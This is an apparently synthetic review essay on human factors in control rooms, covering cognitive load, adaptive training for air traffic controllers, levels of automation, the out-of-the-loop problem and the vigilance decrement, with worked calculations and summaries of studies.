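Afzal and colleagues cite a review of 91 studies that identified 78 physiological measures. The measures looked promising in 72 per cent of the studies, but nobody had yet shown that they were valid across a wide range of tasks.

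Researchers can time operators' reactions on a second task, as they can with students, but how well this measures cognitive load depends on whether all mental tasks use the same capacity.

### One pool of capacity or several

Wickens's multiple-resource theory holds that perceiving and thinking use different mental resources from choosing and carrying out a response. Seeing and hearing also use different resources, as do processing spatial and verbal information. The spatial-verbal division applies to responses too, so moving a switch uses different resources from giving a spoken instruction.

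Suppose a dispatcher is tracing a route through a network diagram while a colleague reads out the names of the repair crews on duty. If she has a single pool of capacity, a more complicated diagram leaves less for listening, and she should miss more names. On Wickens's account, she should miss only a few more, because the diagram is visual and spatial while the names are spoken and verbal. If her colleague instead sends a map of the crews' positions, which is also visual and spatial, the two tasks should interfere a good deal.

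Parkes and Coleman found a pattern of this kind in a driving simulator, where spoken directions worked better than visual ones. This is only modest support for separate mental resources, because drivers can't look at the road and a screen at the same time. We would expect that to cause trouble even if all tasks drew on a single pool of resources.

Cognitive-load theorists don't treat working memory as completely uniform, as their explanation of the modality effect shows. But they still add intrinsic and extraneous load into one total, which has to fit within the available capacity. Under multiple-resource theory, the same total could be manageable or overwhelming, depending on how the demands overlap. The National Research Council describes the W/INDEX model, which estimates workload from the demands of each task and the conflicts between them. Researchers have used versions of it in several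 aviation settings.

The two theories are most useful for different parts of the dispatcher's job. Multiple-resource theory deals mainly with separate tasks that she does at the same time. Element interactivity better describes the problem she faces when a caller reports smoke at a substation and she has to work out how that fits with the diagram. Hearing the report lets her keep her eyes on the screen, but she must still hold both pieces of information in mind and relate them.

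If Wickens's multiple-resource theory is right, the dispatcher's reaction time to a flashing light is a good test of how much visual capacity she has left, but it could miss an overload caused by phone calls.

### Choosing tasks for trainee controllers

Researchers have applied cognitive-load theory to air traffic control training. In *Dynamic problem selection in air traffic control training* (2001), Camp, Paas and colleagues compared a fixed sequence of problems, from simple to complex, with three methods that chose each new problem according to the trainee's performance, mental effort or a combination of the two. Training was more efficient when the choice depended on the trainee, but they cautioned that differences between the methods during training had distorted the efficiency scores.

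Paas, van Merrienboer and Salden (2006), in *Personalised adaptive task selection in air traffic control*, write that the combined measure had some benefits during training, but neither this experiment nor a similar one from 2004 showed it to be better overall than performance or effort alone. Their own experiment compared using the measure to select tasks with letting trainees choose their own.

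The participants were 60 students, about 20 years old on average, who knew nothing about air traffic control. They guided simulated aircraft to set positions and heights while keeping them apart. The researchers worked with professional controllers from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, to grade 77 tasks for complexity:

complexity = c1 + c2 + c3 + 2 × c4

Here c1 counts aircraft that had to leave at a different height from the one they started at, c2 counts pairs approaching each other at the same height, and c3 counts aircraft that would leave the airspace unless the trainee turned them. c4 counts hidden conflicts, where a sensible command would create a new conflict, such as a climb into the path of another aircraft. Hidden conflicts counted double because the trainee had to take in the whole situation and predict what would follow. A task with three approaching pairs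 and one hidden conflict therefore scored 3 + 2, or 5. This method resembles counting interacting elements, but it relies on the judgement of people who do the job.

After each task, one group of 15 trainees received a performance score and rated their effort, both from 1 to 5. The program subtracted effort from performance to decide how many levels to move each trainee up or down. A trainee with a performance score of 3 went up two levels if she rated her effort at 1, and down one if she rated it at 4. A second group of 15 chose their own levels. Each person in these two groups had a counterpart in a comparison group who worked through the same sequence, so any difference between them would come from how well the sequence suited the person.

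During training, the program seemed to work well. Trainees whose tasks it chose practised at higher levels of complexity and averaged 81 per cent for performance, compared with 69 per cent for their counterparts and 75 per cent for those who chose their own tasks.

The results were different on a test of spotting conflicts in still pictures of a radar screen. Trainees who had chosen their own tasks correctly identified 33 conflicts on average, and those who had followed the program identified 26. The groups did about equally well on a further set of unfamiliar control tasks.

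Paas and colleagues suggest that the program moved people on too quickly. It set the difficulty of the next task by overall performance, so a trainee who handled most of a task well but misunderstood one type of conflict would get a harder task before she had corrected the mistake. Trainees who chose their own tasks could stay at the same level and try again. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The result is also a reason to be cautious about judging a training program by how well people do while using it.

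*Dynamic task selection in flight management system training*, by Salden, Paas and colleagues, gives even less reason to expect a general benefit. A flight management system is the computer that pilots program with their route. The study compared a fixed sequence of training tasks, the learner's own choice of tasks, and selection based on self-rated performance and effort, and found no difference in test performance or training efficiency.

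### Finding faults in a chemical plant

Worked examples have had mixed results in process control. *Efficient, Motivational, and Effective Strategies for Complex Learning*, by Darabi, Sikorski and colleagues, reports two experiments in which 67 chemical engineering students diagnosed malfunctions in a computer-simulated plant. Worked examples were more efficient and motivating than ordinary problem-solving practice, but the practice was more effective.

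Cognitive-load researchers usually call training efficient when people perform well relative to the effort they put in. This is a reasonable aim for a teacher with a crowded timetable, but the owner of a chemical plant would presumably accept more effort in training if operators found more faults afterwards.

One possible explanation is that chemical engineering students already know enough about plants to no longer need worked examples. In *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Studying Worked Examples*, Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues (2001) found that inexperienced mechanical trade apprentices did better after studying examples and reported less mental load, but problem solving became the better method once they had more experience.

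Another possibility is that finding a fault depends on deciding where to look next, and a worked example makes that decision for the student. Some evidence supports this too. In another comparison on a simulated plant, chemical engineering students who studied worked examples came to think about the plant more as experts do, yet they were no better at diagnosing its faults than students who had practised solving problems. If the first explanation is right, training should start with examples and phase them out, but if the second is right, even beginners need practice in searching for faults.

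### Separating the fault from the layout

The distinction between intrinsic and extraneous load may be more useful for displays than for training. The Australian operators each had seven screens. They arranged their applications to suit normal work, so during unexpected events they had to look back and forth between distant screens. The procedures for these events were Word documents, which they had to find by hand among hundreds of others. They also had to tell colleagues what they were doing, because the system didn't show it well.

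Suppose one of these operators sees that a line has failed and needs to decide whether a neighbouring line is about to overload. She might have to keep the following in mind:

| Item | Where the load comes from |
|---|---|
| Which line failed | The fault |
| How much power it was carrying | The fault |
| Where that power is flowing now | The fault |
| The present flow on the neighbouring line | The fault |
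| The limit for that line | The fault |
| The line's code in the alarm list, which differs from its name on the diagram | The layout |
| A reading from one screen, while she looks for the limit on another | The layout |
| The title of the procedure, while she searches the folders | The layout |
| Her place in the procedure, while she acts on a different screen | The layout |

The example is invented, and the count is no more exact than the counts for algebra problems, but a designer can use it to ask which items the operator would still need if the display were as good as possible. Five of the nine would remain. The other four are a control-room case of the split-attention effect, and the designer could remove them by using one name for each line, putting the limit beside the flow, and making the alarm open the right procedure next to the controls.

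Expertise might reduce the five items to one or two for an operator who has seen many such failures. It may help less with the other four, because she has arranged her screens for normal work and rarely practises with the layout under pressure. Poor layout would then hinder her most in an emergency, when she has the least mental capacity to spare.

Afzal and colleagues recommend changes of this kind, including better layouts, linked views and closer integration of procedures. They observed operators using only the existing system, so they can't say how much of the extra load came from the layout and how much from the events. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which a digital control room made it easier to collect and combine information but added the work of managing the interface. Operators were also less aware of what their coworkers were doing. Putting everything on one screen could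 add similar work if the operator has to open and close windows to find information.

The redundancy effect is harder to apply to operating machines. A textbook designer can delete a sentence that repeats what the diagram shows. A second pressure gauge also repeats the first one most of the time, but it becomes essential when the first one fails. Lin and colleagues report that operators in simulators sometimes made errors because they didn't consider that an instrument might be faulty, particularly when they were busy. A designer can reasonably put the two gauges side by side, but shouldn't remove one to reduce the load on working memory.

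Matching support to expertise carries over better, provided that "expertise" means experience with the specific situation. A dispatcher with twenty years' service may need no help with a routine switching operation but still be close to a novice when a rare combination of lines fails. It would make sense to give her step-by-step guidance for the rare failure but not for routine work. No experiment described here has tested this on working operators.

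### Quiet shifts

Cognitive-load theory is much less useful when nothing is failing. Its main advice is to remove unnecessary load, but on a quiet night the task may need hardly any mental capacity. The theory doesn't specify how low load can fall before an operator's attention suffers, or how that level might change over a six-hour watch. The National Research Council warns that light traffic can leave controllers bored and less alert, which can affect how they handle an emergency.

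Efficiency scores could be misleading. An operator who reports almost no effort while the plant runs normally would look highly efficient even if she had stopped paying attention. The air traffic control program responded to low effort by setting a harder task, but a real control room can't make the work harder by causing another line to fail.

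## What does automation do to workload and performance?

Automation removes some of an operator's work but adds other tasks, such as setting up the software, checking that it is working properly, and figuring out what has happened when it isn't. These tasks also take mental capacity, and they may come at a worse moment than the work they replaced.

### Measured workload in signalling, nuclear control and driving

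Rail signalling shows both effects. Signallers in Britain decide which train goes first through a junction and set its route, with widely varying amounts of automation to help them. With auto-routes, a signaller chooses a route in advance and the system sends every arriving train along it until the signaller cancels it. Automatic Route Setting (ARS) software reads the timetable, resolves conflicts between trains and sets almost all the routes.

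| Job | Manual | Auto-routes | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice an arriving train | Signaller | System | System |
| Check its route, timing and conflicts | Signaller | Signaller | System |
| Decide the route | Signaller | Signaller | System |
| Set the route at the right time | Signaller | System | System |
| Extra work | None | Setting up and cancelling paths | Anticipating the software and holding it back |

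In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson compared the three arrangements on a training simulator. Six signallers from a large London signal box took part, each with at least five years' experience there. Each man worked through the same half-hour of timetable three times, rating his workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes. Halfway through, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station, so he had to send trains around it.

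| Arrangement | Workload before the closure | Workload after the closure | Score against the timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 4.4 | About 5.5 | 75% |
| Auto-routes | 3.3 | 4.4 | 82% |
| ARS | 1.8 | 3.7 | 85% |

Workload fell with each increase in automation, and the trains ran closer to time. Most of the gain in punctuality came from auto-routes, the simpler system. The further gain from ARS was too small to be statistically reliable, and two of the six signallers scored higher with auto-routes than with ARS.

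The extra work came at different times. With auto-routes, workload ratings started high while the signallers set up their paths, then dropped. With ARS, workload roughly doubled when the platform closed, because signallers who had been leaving the routing to the software suddenly had to route trains themselves. They also spent more time placing "reminders", which are markers that prevent anyone, including the software, from setting a route over a piece of track. Reminders are meant to protect closed track, but signallers have learned to use them as an easy way to stop ARS from setting a poor route.

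Balfe and colleagues suggest that ARS could count as "clumsy" automation, meaning that it helps when an operator has little to do and gets in the way when she is busy. Pilots have made the same complaint about cockpit automation. The label seems a little harsh. Workload rose most steeply with ARS, but even after the closure the signallers rated it lower than with either alternative. The experiment had only six participants and 15 minutes of disruption, though, so it can't show what happens as delays build up over several hours.

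In research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues found something closer to the opposite (*Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*). In one experiment, 45 people with no nuclear experience followed a 25-step emergency procedure in a simulated control room. Under "management by consent", the software proposed an action at each step and waited for approval. Under "management by exception", it carried out the action unless the participant stopped it within a set time. The software made mistakes on two of the steps, and participants knew it wasn't perfect.

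Average ratings of time pressure rose from 19 to 28 out of 100 under the second arrangement, which the researchers had expected to be less work. Overall scores on the NASA-TLX questionnaire rose from 22 to 25, which could be chance, but participants' ratings during the task were also higher. The increase was in checking instruments and operating controls. Watching an instrument for a change, which had been the most demanding job under consent, became the least demanding.

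A likely explanation is that participants under exception no longer had to approve each step but had limited time to check it and raise any objection, whereas under consent they could take as long as they liked. All the ratings were low, so the experiment doesn't suggest that real operators would be overloaded, but it does show that giving a machine more authority doesn't necessarily make the person's job easier.

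Research on driving suggests that the work automation removes and the work it adds can roughly cancel out. In a partly automated car, the system steers and controls the speed, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. Average workload differed by only 0.04 standard deviations between manual and partly automated driving.

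The results behind that average differed somewhat by type of measure. Drivers rated automation as less work, by 0.23 standard deviations, but the difference was not reliable. Bodily measures showed no difference. Behavioural tests, nearly all of which timed drivers' responses to a signal every few seconds, suggested slightly more workload with automation, by 0.13 standard deviations. Slow responses are hard to interpret, though, because they could come from a driver who has little spare capacity while supervising the automation or from one who has stopped paying much attention to anything.

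When drivers had a second task in both conditions, they rated manual driving as considerably more work than automated driving, by 0.58 standard deviations, but there was hardly any difference without a second task. Perhaps supervising a car leaves more room for other activities than steering it does, and drivers notice this only when they have something else to do.

With the automation on, drivers looked away from the road more, by about half a standard deviation. The evidence that they also did more unrelated tasks, such as using a phone, is weaker, because the effect was large in three simulator samples but small and unreliable in seven samples on real roads. A designer who measured only workload would conclude that the automation had changed very little, and would miss the change in where drivers were looking.

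### The out-of-the-loop problem

An operator with a comfortable workload may still be badly placed to take over. The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty operators have in noticing a fault or resuming control after a machine has been doing the work. Suppose a dispatcher has been rerouting power herself all night. When a line fails, she remembers that the neighbouring line is already carrying extra power because she put it there an hour ago. If software did the rerouting, that information is on one of her screens, but she has to find it and realise that it matters.

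In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris compared five levels of automation in a navigation task. They used an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to recommend decisions. At the lowest level, people decided without help. At the next three levels, the system gave advice, acted only if the person agreed, or acted unless the person vetoed it. At the highest level, the system decided alone. Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to make the decisions themselves.

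People who had worked with more automation generally took longer to make decisions after the failure. Before it, they had understood less of the situation, although they had perceived the basic facts about as well as everyone else. Full automation did more harm than intermediate levels of automation.

Endsley and Kiris considered several causes. Operators may lose skill, get less feedback from the system, or become complacent and check it too rarely. They thought the most likely cause in their experiment was a shift from active to passive thinking. Someone who watches a program choose a route can read the facts without comparing the options or working out what each fact implies, as they would have to if they were choosing the route themselves.

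Two features of the experiment support this explanation. Participants' workload ratings didn't change reliably with the amount of automation, so it's hard to attribute their loss of understanding to an easier job. They also had no other task to distract them. The experiment is less informative about loss of skill, which would presumably take much longer than a laboratory session. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge had already raised the concern that process operators would lose their skills.

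### Does more automation make failures worse?

Later experiments gave mixed results, and most were too small to settle much on their own. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 of them, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They expected that as a machine takes over more of the job, performance would improve while the machine works and suffer more when it fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, compares this pattern to felling trees, which fall harder the higher they are.

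Few of the original papers gave the size of their effects, so the team ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and then by result. They measured how well the two orders matched using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when they are opposite. For example, an experiment with manual control, an adviser and a fully automatic system has three pairs to compare. If the more automated system does better in two pairs and worse in one, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. The team treated differences that weren't statistically significant as ties.

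| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Results as automation increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 no change, 1 worse |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 3 no change, 1 better |
| Workload, by self-rating | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no change, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 lower, 4 no change, 2 higher |

Of the four results, the benefit in routine use has the strongest support and the fall in workload has the weakest, with only borderline statistical significance. The weak workload result fits the mixed evidence from signalling, nuclear control and driving. On average, awareness and performance after a failure were worse with more automation, as expected, but several experiments found no measurable harm.

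Tau also doesn't measure the size of a change. A system that saves one second every time and a system that saves an hour every time would both score 1. The figures therefore show how consistently more automation goes with better or worse results, but a designer can't judge from them alone whether the benefit is worth the risk.

The meta-analysis is best known for its claim about six of the experiments, in which the systems differed in whether they only analysed information or also chose an action. The trade-off looked much sharper in these experiments, with a tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and her colleagues concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if their ability to take over matters. They compared this with the benefit students get from generating answers.

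The advice is plausible and agrees with Endsley and Kiris's explanation. But the figure of −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. This is too little evidence to treat the step from analysis to action as the point where automation is known to become dangerous.

The team's results also suggested that each increase in automation, even at low levels, brings some benefit and some risk. They therefore rejected the common view that a medium degree of automation is best.

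A later experiment with better-practised participants found the same trade-off. In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015), 16 employees of Idaho National Laboratory, four of whom had worked as process operators, ran a simulated chemical plant. They had to keep tank levels, a temperature and two concentrations within limits. Each spent about ten hours on the experiment and had to keep the plant running for ten minutes without a shutdown before the scored trials began.

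The participants worked with four arrangements: manual control, automatic control, an intermediate version in which the software proposed actions for approval, and an adaptable version in which participants chose which parts of the plant to hand over to the software. From time to time, a customer changed an order or a pump developed a fault. For the minute after each event, the researchers counted the seconds during which at least one reading was out of range.

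| Arrangement | Minute after production resumed with a changed order | Minute after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
| Intermediate | 6.7 seconds | 7.0 seconds |
| Adaptable | 2.2 seconds | 11.9 seconds |
| Automatic | 1.0 second | 16.7 seconds |

The two columns run in opposite directions, just as the tree-felling analogy implies. Workload ratings also fell steadily from manual to automatic control.

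The evidence about awareness is much weaker. The researchers sometimes froze the screen and asked participants what had happened in the past three minutes. Scores averaged 5.81 out of 6 under manual control and 5.73 under automatic control. Le Blanc and colleagues count this as poorer awareness with automation, but a gap this small can hardly explain why faults kept the plant out of range nearly three times as long. The questions may have been too easy to detect a real difference, or people may have known what was happening but been slower to start acting on it.

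### The dispute over expert operators

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubted that results like these apply to complex work. By their count, only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students, and one of those four used military personnel on a task outside their expertise. More automation improved routine performance in one of the four experiments, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect.

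*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) then tested the predictions on licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. The crews used computerised procedures with four degrees of automation, starting from manual. They first tested the valves that relieve pressure in the reactor system. One valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another to block the leak. The stuck valve caused trouble again during a later disturbance, and once more when the reactor shut down automatically.

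More automation didn't reliably change the crews' workload or how well they dealt with the valve. Their situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the automation had not failed. The model predicts what happens when automation breaks down or gives bad advice, but in the simulator a plant valve had broken while the procedure software still worked. The test therefore couldn't show whether crews had come to depend on the software. They also pointed out that software that helps crews manage faults might well improve their handling of a stuck valve.

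They also questioned how the experiment measured awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their answers with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The experiment didn't measure routine performance, so the researchers couldn't compare normal use with failure. It also had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a real effect. The operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, a result that Jamieson and Skraaning had played down.

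Jamieson and Skraaning answered the concern about statistical power well. They added data from two more scenarios, which by their calculation gave them a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect, and still found none on response time or task performance. On awareness, they noted that the meta-analysis had also used some very indirect measures, such as counting a missed fault as evidence of poor awareness. Their complaint about double standards is fair, but it doesn't make their own measure any better. They were also wary of the operators' reports, since people may dislike a new system for being unfamiliar.

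The objection about the valve is harder to settle. When the valve stuck, the software couldn't go on to the next step because the conditions for that step hadn't been met. An engineer could say the software worked correctly, but a crew member who had been relying on it might say it stopped helping just when she needed it.

In 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification of automation failures that included much more than sudden breakdowns. Automation can fail by losing power or a sensor, by working exactly as designed in conditions its designers never considered, or by hiding a fault while compensating for it. For example, a controller that opens a valve wider to make up for a leak will keep the level steady until the valve is fully open. Automation can also fail by changing how it works without making this clear to the operator.

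Fifteen commentaries followed. Many commentators agreed that experiments use too narrow a range of failures. Two of them, Kanaan and Donmez, had examined research on automated vehicles and found only two studies in which the automation ran into an unforeseen or hidden problem. Others wanted a classification that would explain causes or guide design, which Skraaning and Jamieson said they had never set out to provide. They also feared that if every bad outcome counted as an automation failure, the term would become too vague to test.

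The nuclear experiment is good evidence that more automation need not make expert crews worse at handling a fault in the plant. It is much weaker evidence about how they would respond to a wrong instruction from the software. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far their model applies to complex work, and they ask for more experiments of the same realistic kind.

### How rare do failures have to be?

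Even if the trade-off is real, it doesn't follow that less automation is better. That depends on how often failures happen and how much they cost. Suppose a highly automated system costs 1 unit each time someone uses it normally and 100 units when it fails. A moderately automated one costs 2 units in normal use, because the operator has more to do, but only 40 when it fails, because she is readier to take over. The units could be money or minutes of disruption. If p is the share of occasions on which the automation fails, the average costs are:

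high automation = 1 × (1 − p) + 100 × p = 1 + 99p

moderate automation = 2 × (1 − p) + 40 × p = 2 + 38p

The two are equal when 61p = 1, so high automation is better on this measure only if failures occur on fewer than one in 61 occasions, or about 1.6 per cent.

| Occasions with a failure | High automation | Moderate automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.50 | 2.19 |
| 1% | 1.99 | 2.38 |
| 2% | 2.98 | 2.76 |
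| 5% | 5.95 | 3.90 |

With these invented costs, a system that works 98 per cent of the time isn't reliable enough to justify high automation. Balfe and colleagues cite an estimate that automation less than 70 per cent reliable is worse than none, but no single figure can suit every job. If a failure under high automation cost 400 units instead of 100, the break-even failure rate would fall to about 0.3 per cent. If better displays or training cut the cost to 60, it would rise to almost 5 per cent.

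The same calculation gives a very different result for the simulated chemical plant. Under automatic control, the plant spent 7.0 fewer seconds out of range than under manual control in the minute after a changed order, but 10.9 more in the minute after a fault. By this measure, automatic control is better unless faults make up more than about 39 per cent of events. Slower recovery alone is therefore a weak argument against automation, but it becomes a strong one when a few extra seconds can lead to something much worse, such as a blackout or a collision.

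A designer will rarely know the probability of failure, p, with any confidence, and her estimate will depend on what she counts as a failure. Suppose the software breaks down on 1 per cent of occasions and meets a situation its designers hadn't foreseen on another 1 per cent, with the same consequences in both cases. She will choose high automation if she counts only the breakdowns, but the moderate version if she counts both.

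## Why do people miss rare events when watching reliable machines?

The harm a failure does depends partly on how soon the operator notices it. People often notice late or not at all, even when watching for failures is their only job. The wartime radar operators who prompted Norman Mackworth's research were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more signals the longer they searched for German submarines.

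### Mackworth's clock test

When the Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, Mackworth built a simple substitute for a radar screen. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank white surface, one step per second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred movements, and the person watching had to report each skip.

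People become worse at detecting signals the longer they keep watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a survey of research on watchkeeping, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch, then declined more slowly. In later experiments with other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

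A half-hour break restored performance fully, so the participants could still see the skips. Mackworth also had some people wait for a telephone message while they watched. Waiting made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when someone phoned after an hour and urged them to try harder. It isn't clear whether the encouragement or the interruption helped. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, favour the interruption, and write that simply urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

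### Sensitivity and reluctance

An operator who misses a fault may have been unable to tell it from normal fluctuation, or may have noticed something odd and decided it wasn't worth reporting. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by counting false alarms (reports of a signal that wasn't there) as well as hits. It uses both counts to measure sensitivity (d′), which is how well a person can tell signals from other events, and the criterion (c), which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a signal.

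d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 2.3 per cent becomes −2. Suppose an operator starts her watch with a hit rate of 84 per cent, which later falls to 69 per cent:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
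|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 2.3% | 1.0 + 2.0 = 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Later, if she is more reluctant | 69% | 0.6% | 0.5 + 2.5 = 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Later, if she is less sensitive | 69% | 6.7% | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 | 0.5 |

She misses 31 per cent of signals in both later cases, but her false alarms rise in one and fall in the other. If she has become reluctant to report signals, a designer might help by making it easy to report a doubtful reading without embarrassment. If she has become less sensitive to them, making the signal clearer would be better.

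Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about why people detect fewer events the longer they watch. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people grew more reluctant to report an event. Jane Mackworth and a colleague, using a clock hand that sometimes paused, found a loss of sensitivity, meaning that people became worse at telling events from non-events. In the 1970s Raja Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions then found losses of sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks.

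Some of those losses may come only from the way d′ is calculated. If the reluctant operator sees just 75 harmless events in each period and has a false-alarm rate of 0.6 per cent, she will usually make no false alarms. Since z is undefined for a rate of zero, researchers have to substitute a small rate, such as 1 per cent. Her d′ is then 0.5 + 2.3, or 2.8, so she seems to have lost some sensitivity when she has only become more cautious.

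David Thomson and colleagues tested this idea by asking people to pick out words for four-legged animals. For one group, they included words for other kinds of creature, which were easier to mistake for targets. When they compared responses to the four-legged animals with responses to these similar words, sensitivity no longer declined, but people still grew more reluctant to respond.

A person can also miss a signal because she is looking away or thinking about something else. During such a lapse she reports nothing, so her hits and false alarms both fall, much as they would if she were reluctant to report signals. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani varied the strength of the signals, because someone who misses an obvious one has probably stopped attending. They found evidence of lower sensitivity, more reluctance and more lapses. Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to rule out a real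 loss of sensitivity, but they want researchers to repeat the older comparisons with methods that avoid the artefact.

People may become more reluctant to report signals during a watch because they start out expecting too many and then learn how rare they are. An analysis of 30 studies supports this explanation. An operator with a very reliable machine will therefore probably want stronger evidence before she believes that something is wrong.

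### Is watching too hard or too easy?

Depletion theory holds that keeping attention on a dull display uses up mental resources faster than a person can restore them. People do tend to report stress and fatigue after monitoring tasks, and their performance falls more steeply when signals are hard to distinguish. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes experiments in which accuracy also fell further when people had to use spatial working memory.

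The theory's weakness is that nobody has shown which resource runs out. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, note that "cognitive resources" still has no clear definition, and that the brain uses energy at a nearly constant rate whether a person is working or resting.

Mindlessness theory takes the opposite view, that watching is too easy and so monotonous that people become bored and respond without much thought. A related theory emphasises mind wandering. Thomson and colleagues propose that a person's total capacity for attention stays the same during a watch, but her control over it weakens, so more of it goes to unrelated thoughts and less to the display.

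Mark Young and Neville Stanton, who studied drivers using automation, proposed in 2002 that mental capacity itself shrinks when demand is low. Suppose a driver normally has 100 units of capacity and an emergency needs 80. If an hour of supervising the car has reduced her capacity to 60, the emergency will overload her. If her mind had only wandered, she would still have all 100 units and could use them as soon as something caught her attention. The two explanations are hard to distinguish in tests because a slow response could come from either cause.

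The explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when a designer gives the watcher more to do:

| Explanation | Why performance falls | Expected effect of more demand |
|---|---|---|
| Depletion | Watching uses up resources | A steeper fall |
| Mindlessness | The task is too dull to hold attention | A shallower fall |
| Mind wandering | Control over attention weakens | A shallower fall if the extra work is engaging, a steeper one if it strains control |
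| Shrinking capacity | Capacity adjusts to low demand | A shallower fall if demand rises moderately, but trouble if it jumps |

Hemmerich, Lupiáñez and Martín-Arévalo (2024), in *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, tested the effect of demand by changing the instructions while keeping the screen the same. Participants saw rows of arrows, occasionally interrupted by a red countdown. In the single task, they responded only when the central arrow was out of line. In the dual task, they also had to stop the countdown, and in the triple task, they did both and reported which way the central arrow pointed.

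An earlier experiment by Luna and colleagues found that detection declined over time in the single and triple tasks but not in the dual task, suggesting that two tasks were about the right load. Hemmerich and colleagues could not reproduce this. Detection declined in all three versions, and it declined most in the triple task, as depletion theory predicts. However, the triple-task results came from 120 people in earlier studies, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Half of the participants also received weak electrical brain stimulation, which reduced the decline only in the triple task.

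Older experiments conflict too. When Harry Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, their performance began to fall from the first signal. Jack Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 places for several hours and found little or no decline in performance. But those participants missed signals throughout, so their performance had less room to decline.

One experiment can't settle the question, because tasks can be demanding in different ways. An extra display adds searching, a memory requirement adds load on working memory, and an interesting task may keep people awake. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will explain every case, and Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still describe the cause of the decrement as a central question for the field.

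Researchers have less evidence from real shifts. Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026), in *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, measured 38 working air traffic controllers before and after their shifts. Bodily signs of arousal had declined, but the group did no worse on a standard reaction-time test. The researchers suggest that underload fits quiet monitoring better, and depletion fits busy monitoring. The test couldn't measure how alert the controllers were mid-shift, because they had to stop work to take it.

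### Other tasks and constant reliability

Mackworth's participants only had to watch, but operators of automated systems usually have other work as well. An experiment in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) shows how much that other work can matter.

Forty people ran a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, either low or high, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

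After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than those using automation with variable reliability. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, add that participants detected more than 70 per cent of malfunctions when they did the monitoring by hand, but far fewer when the automation did it while they handled other tasks. When monitoring the automation was their only task, they detected its failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or variable.

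Most likely, the tasks compete for attention. People who neglect the tracking task see the error at once, but neglecting a gauge usually has no visible consequence. In other studies, operators looked at the raw information less often when automation was handling it. The changes in reliability may have reminded people to keep watching the gauges, while those with constant reliability had no such reminder.

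In Mackworth's clock test, by contrast, performance fell without any competing task. An operator with several jobs can therefore miss a fault because she has turned to something else, or because she has watched for too long. Giving her less to do might help with the first problem but make the second worse.

### Complacency and automation bias

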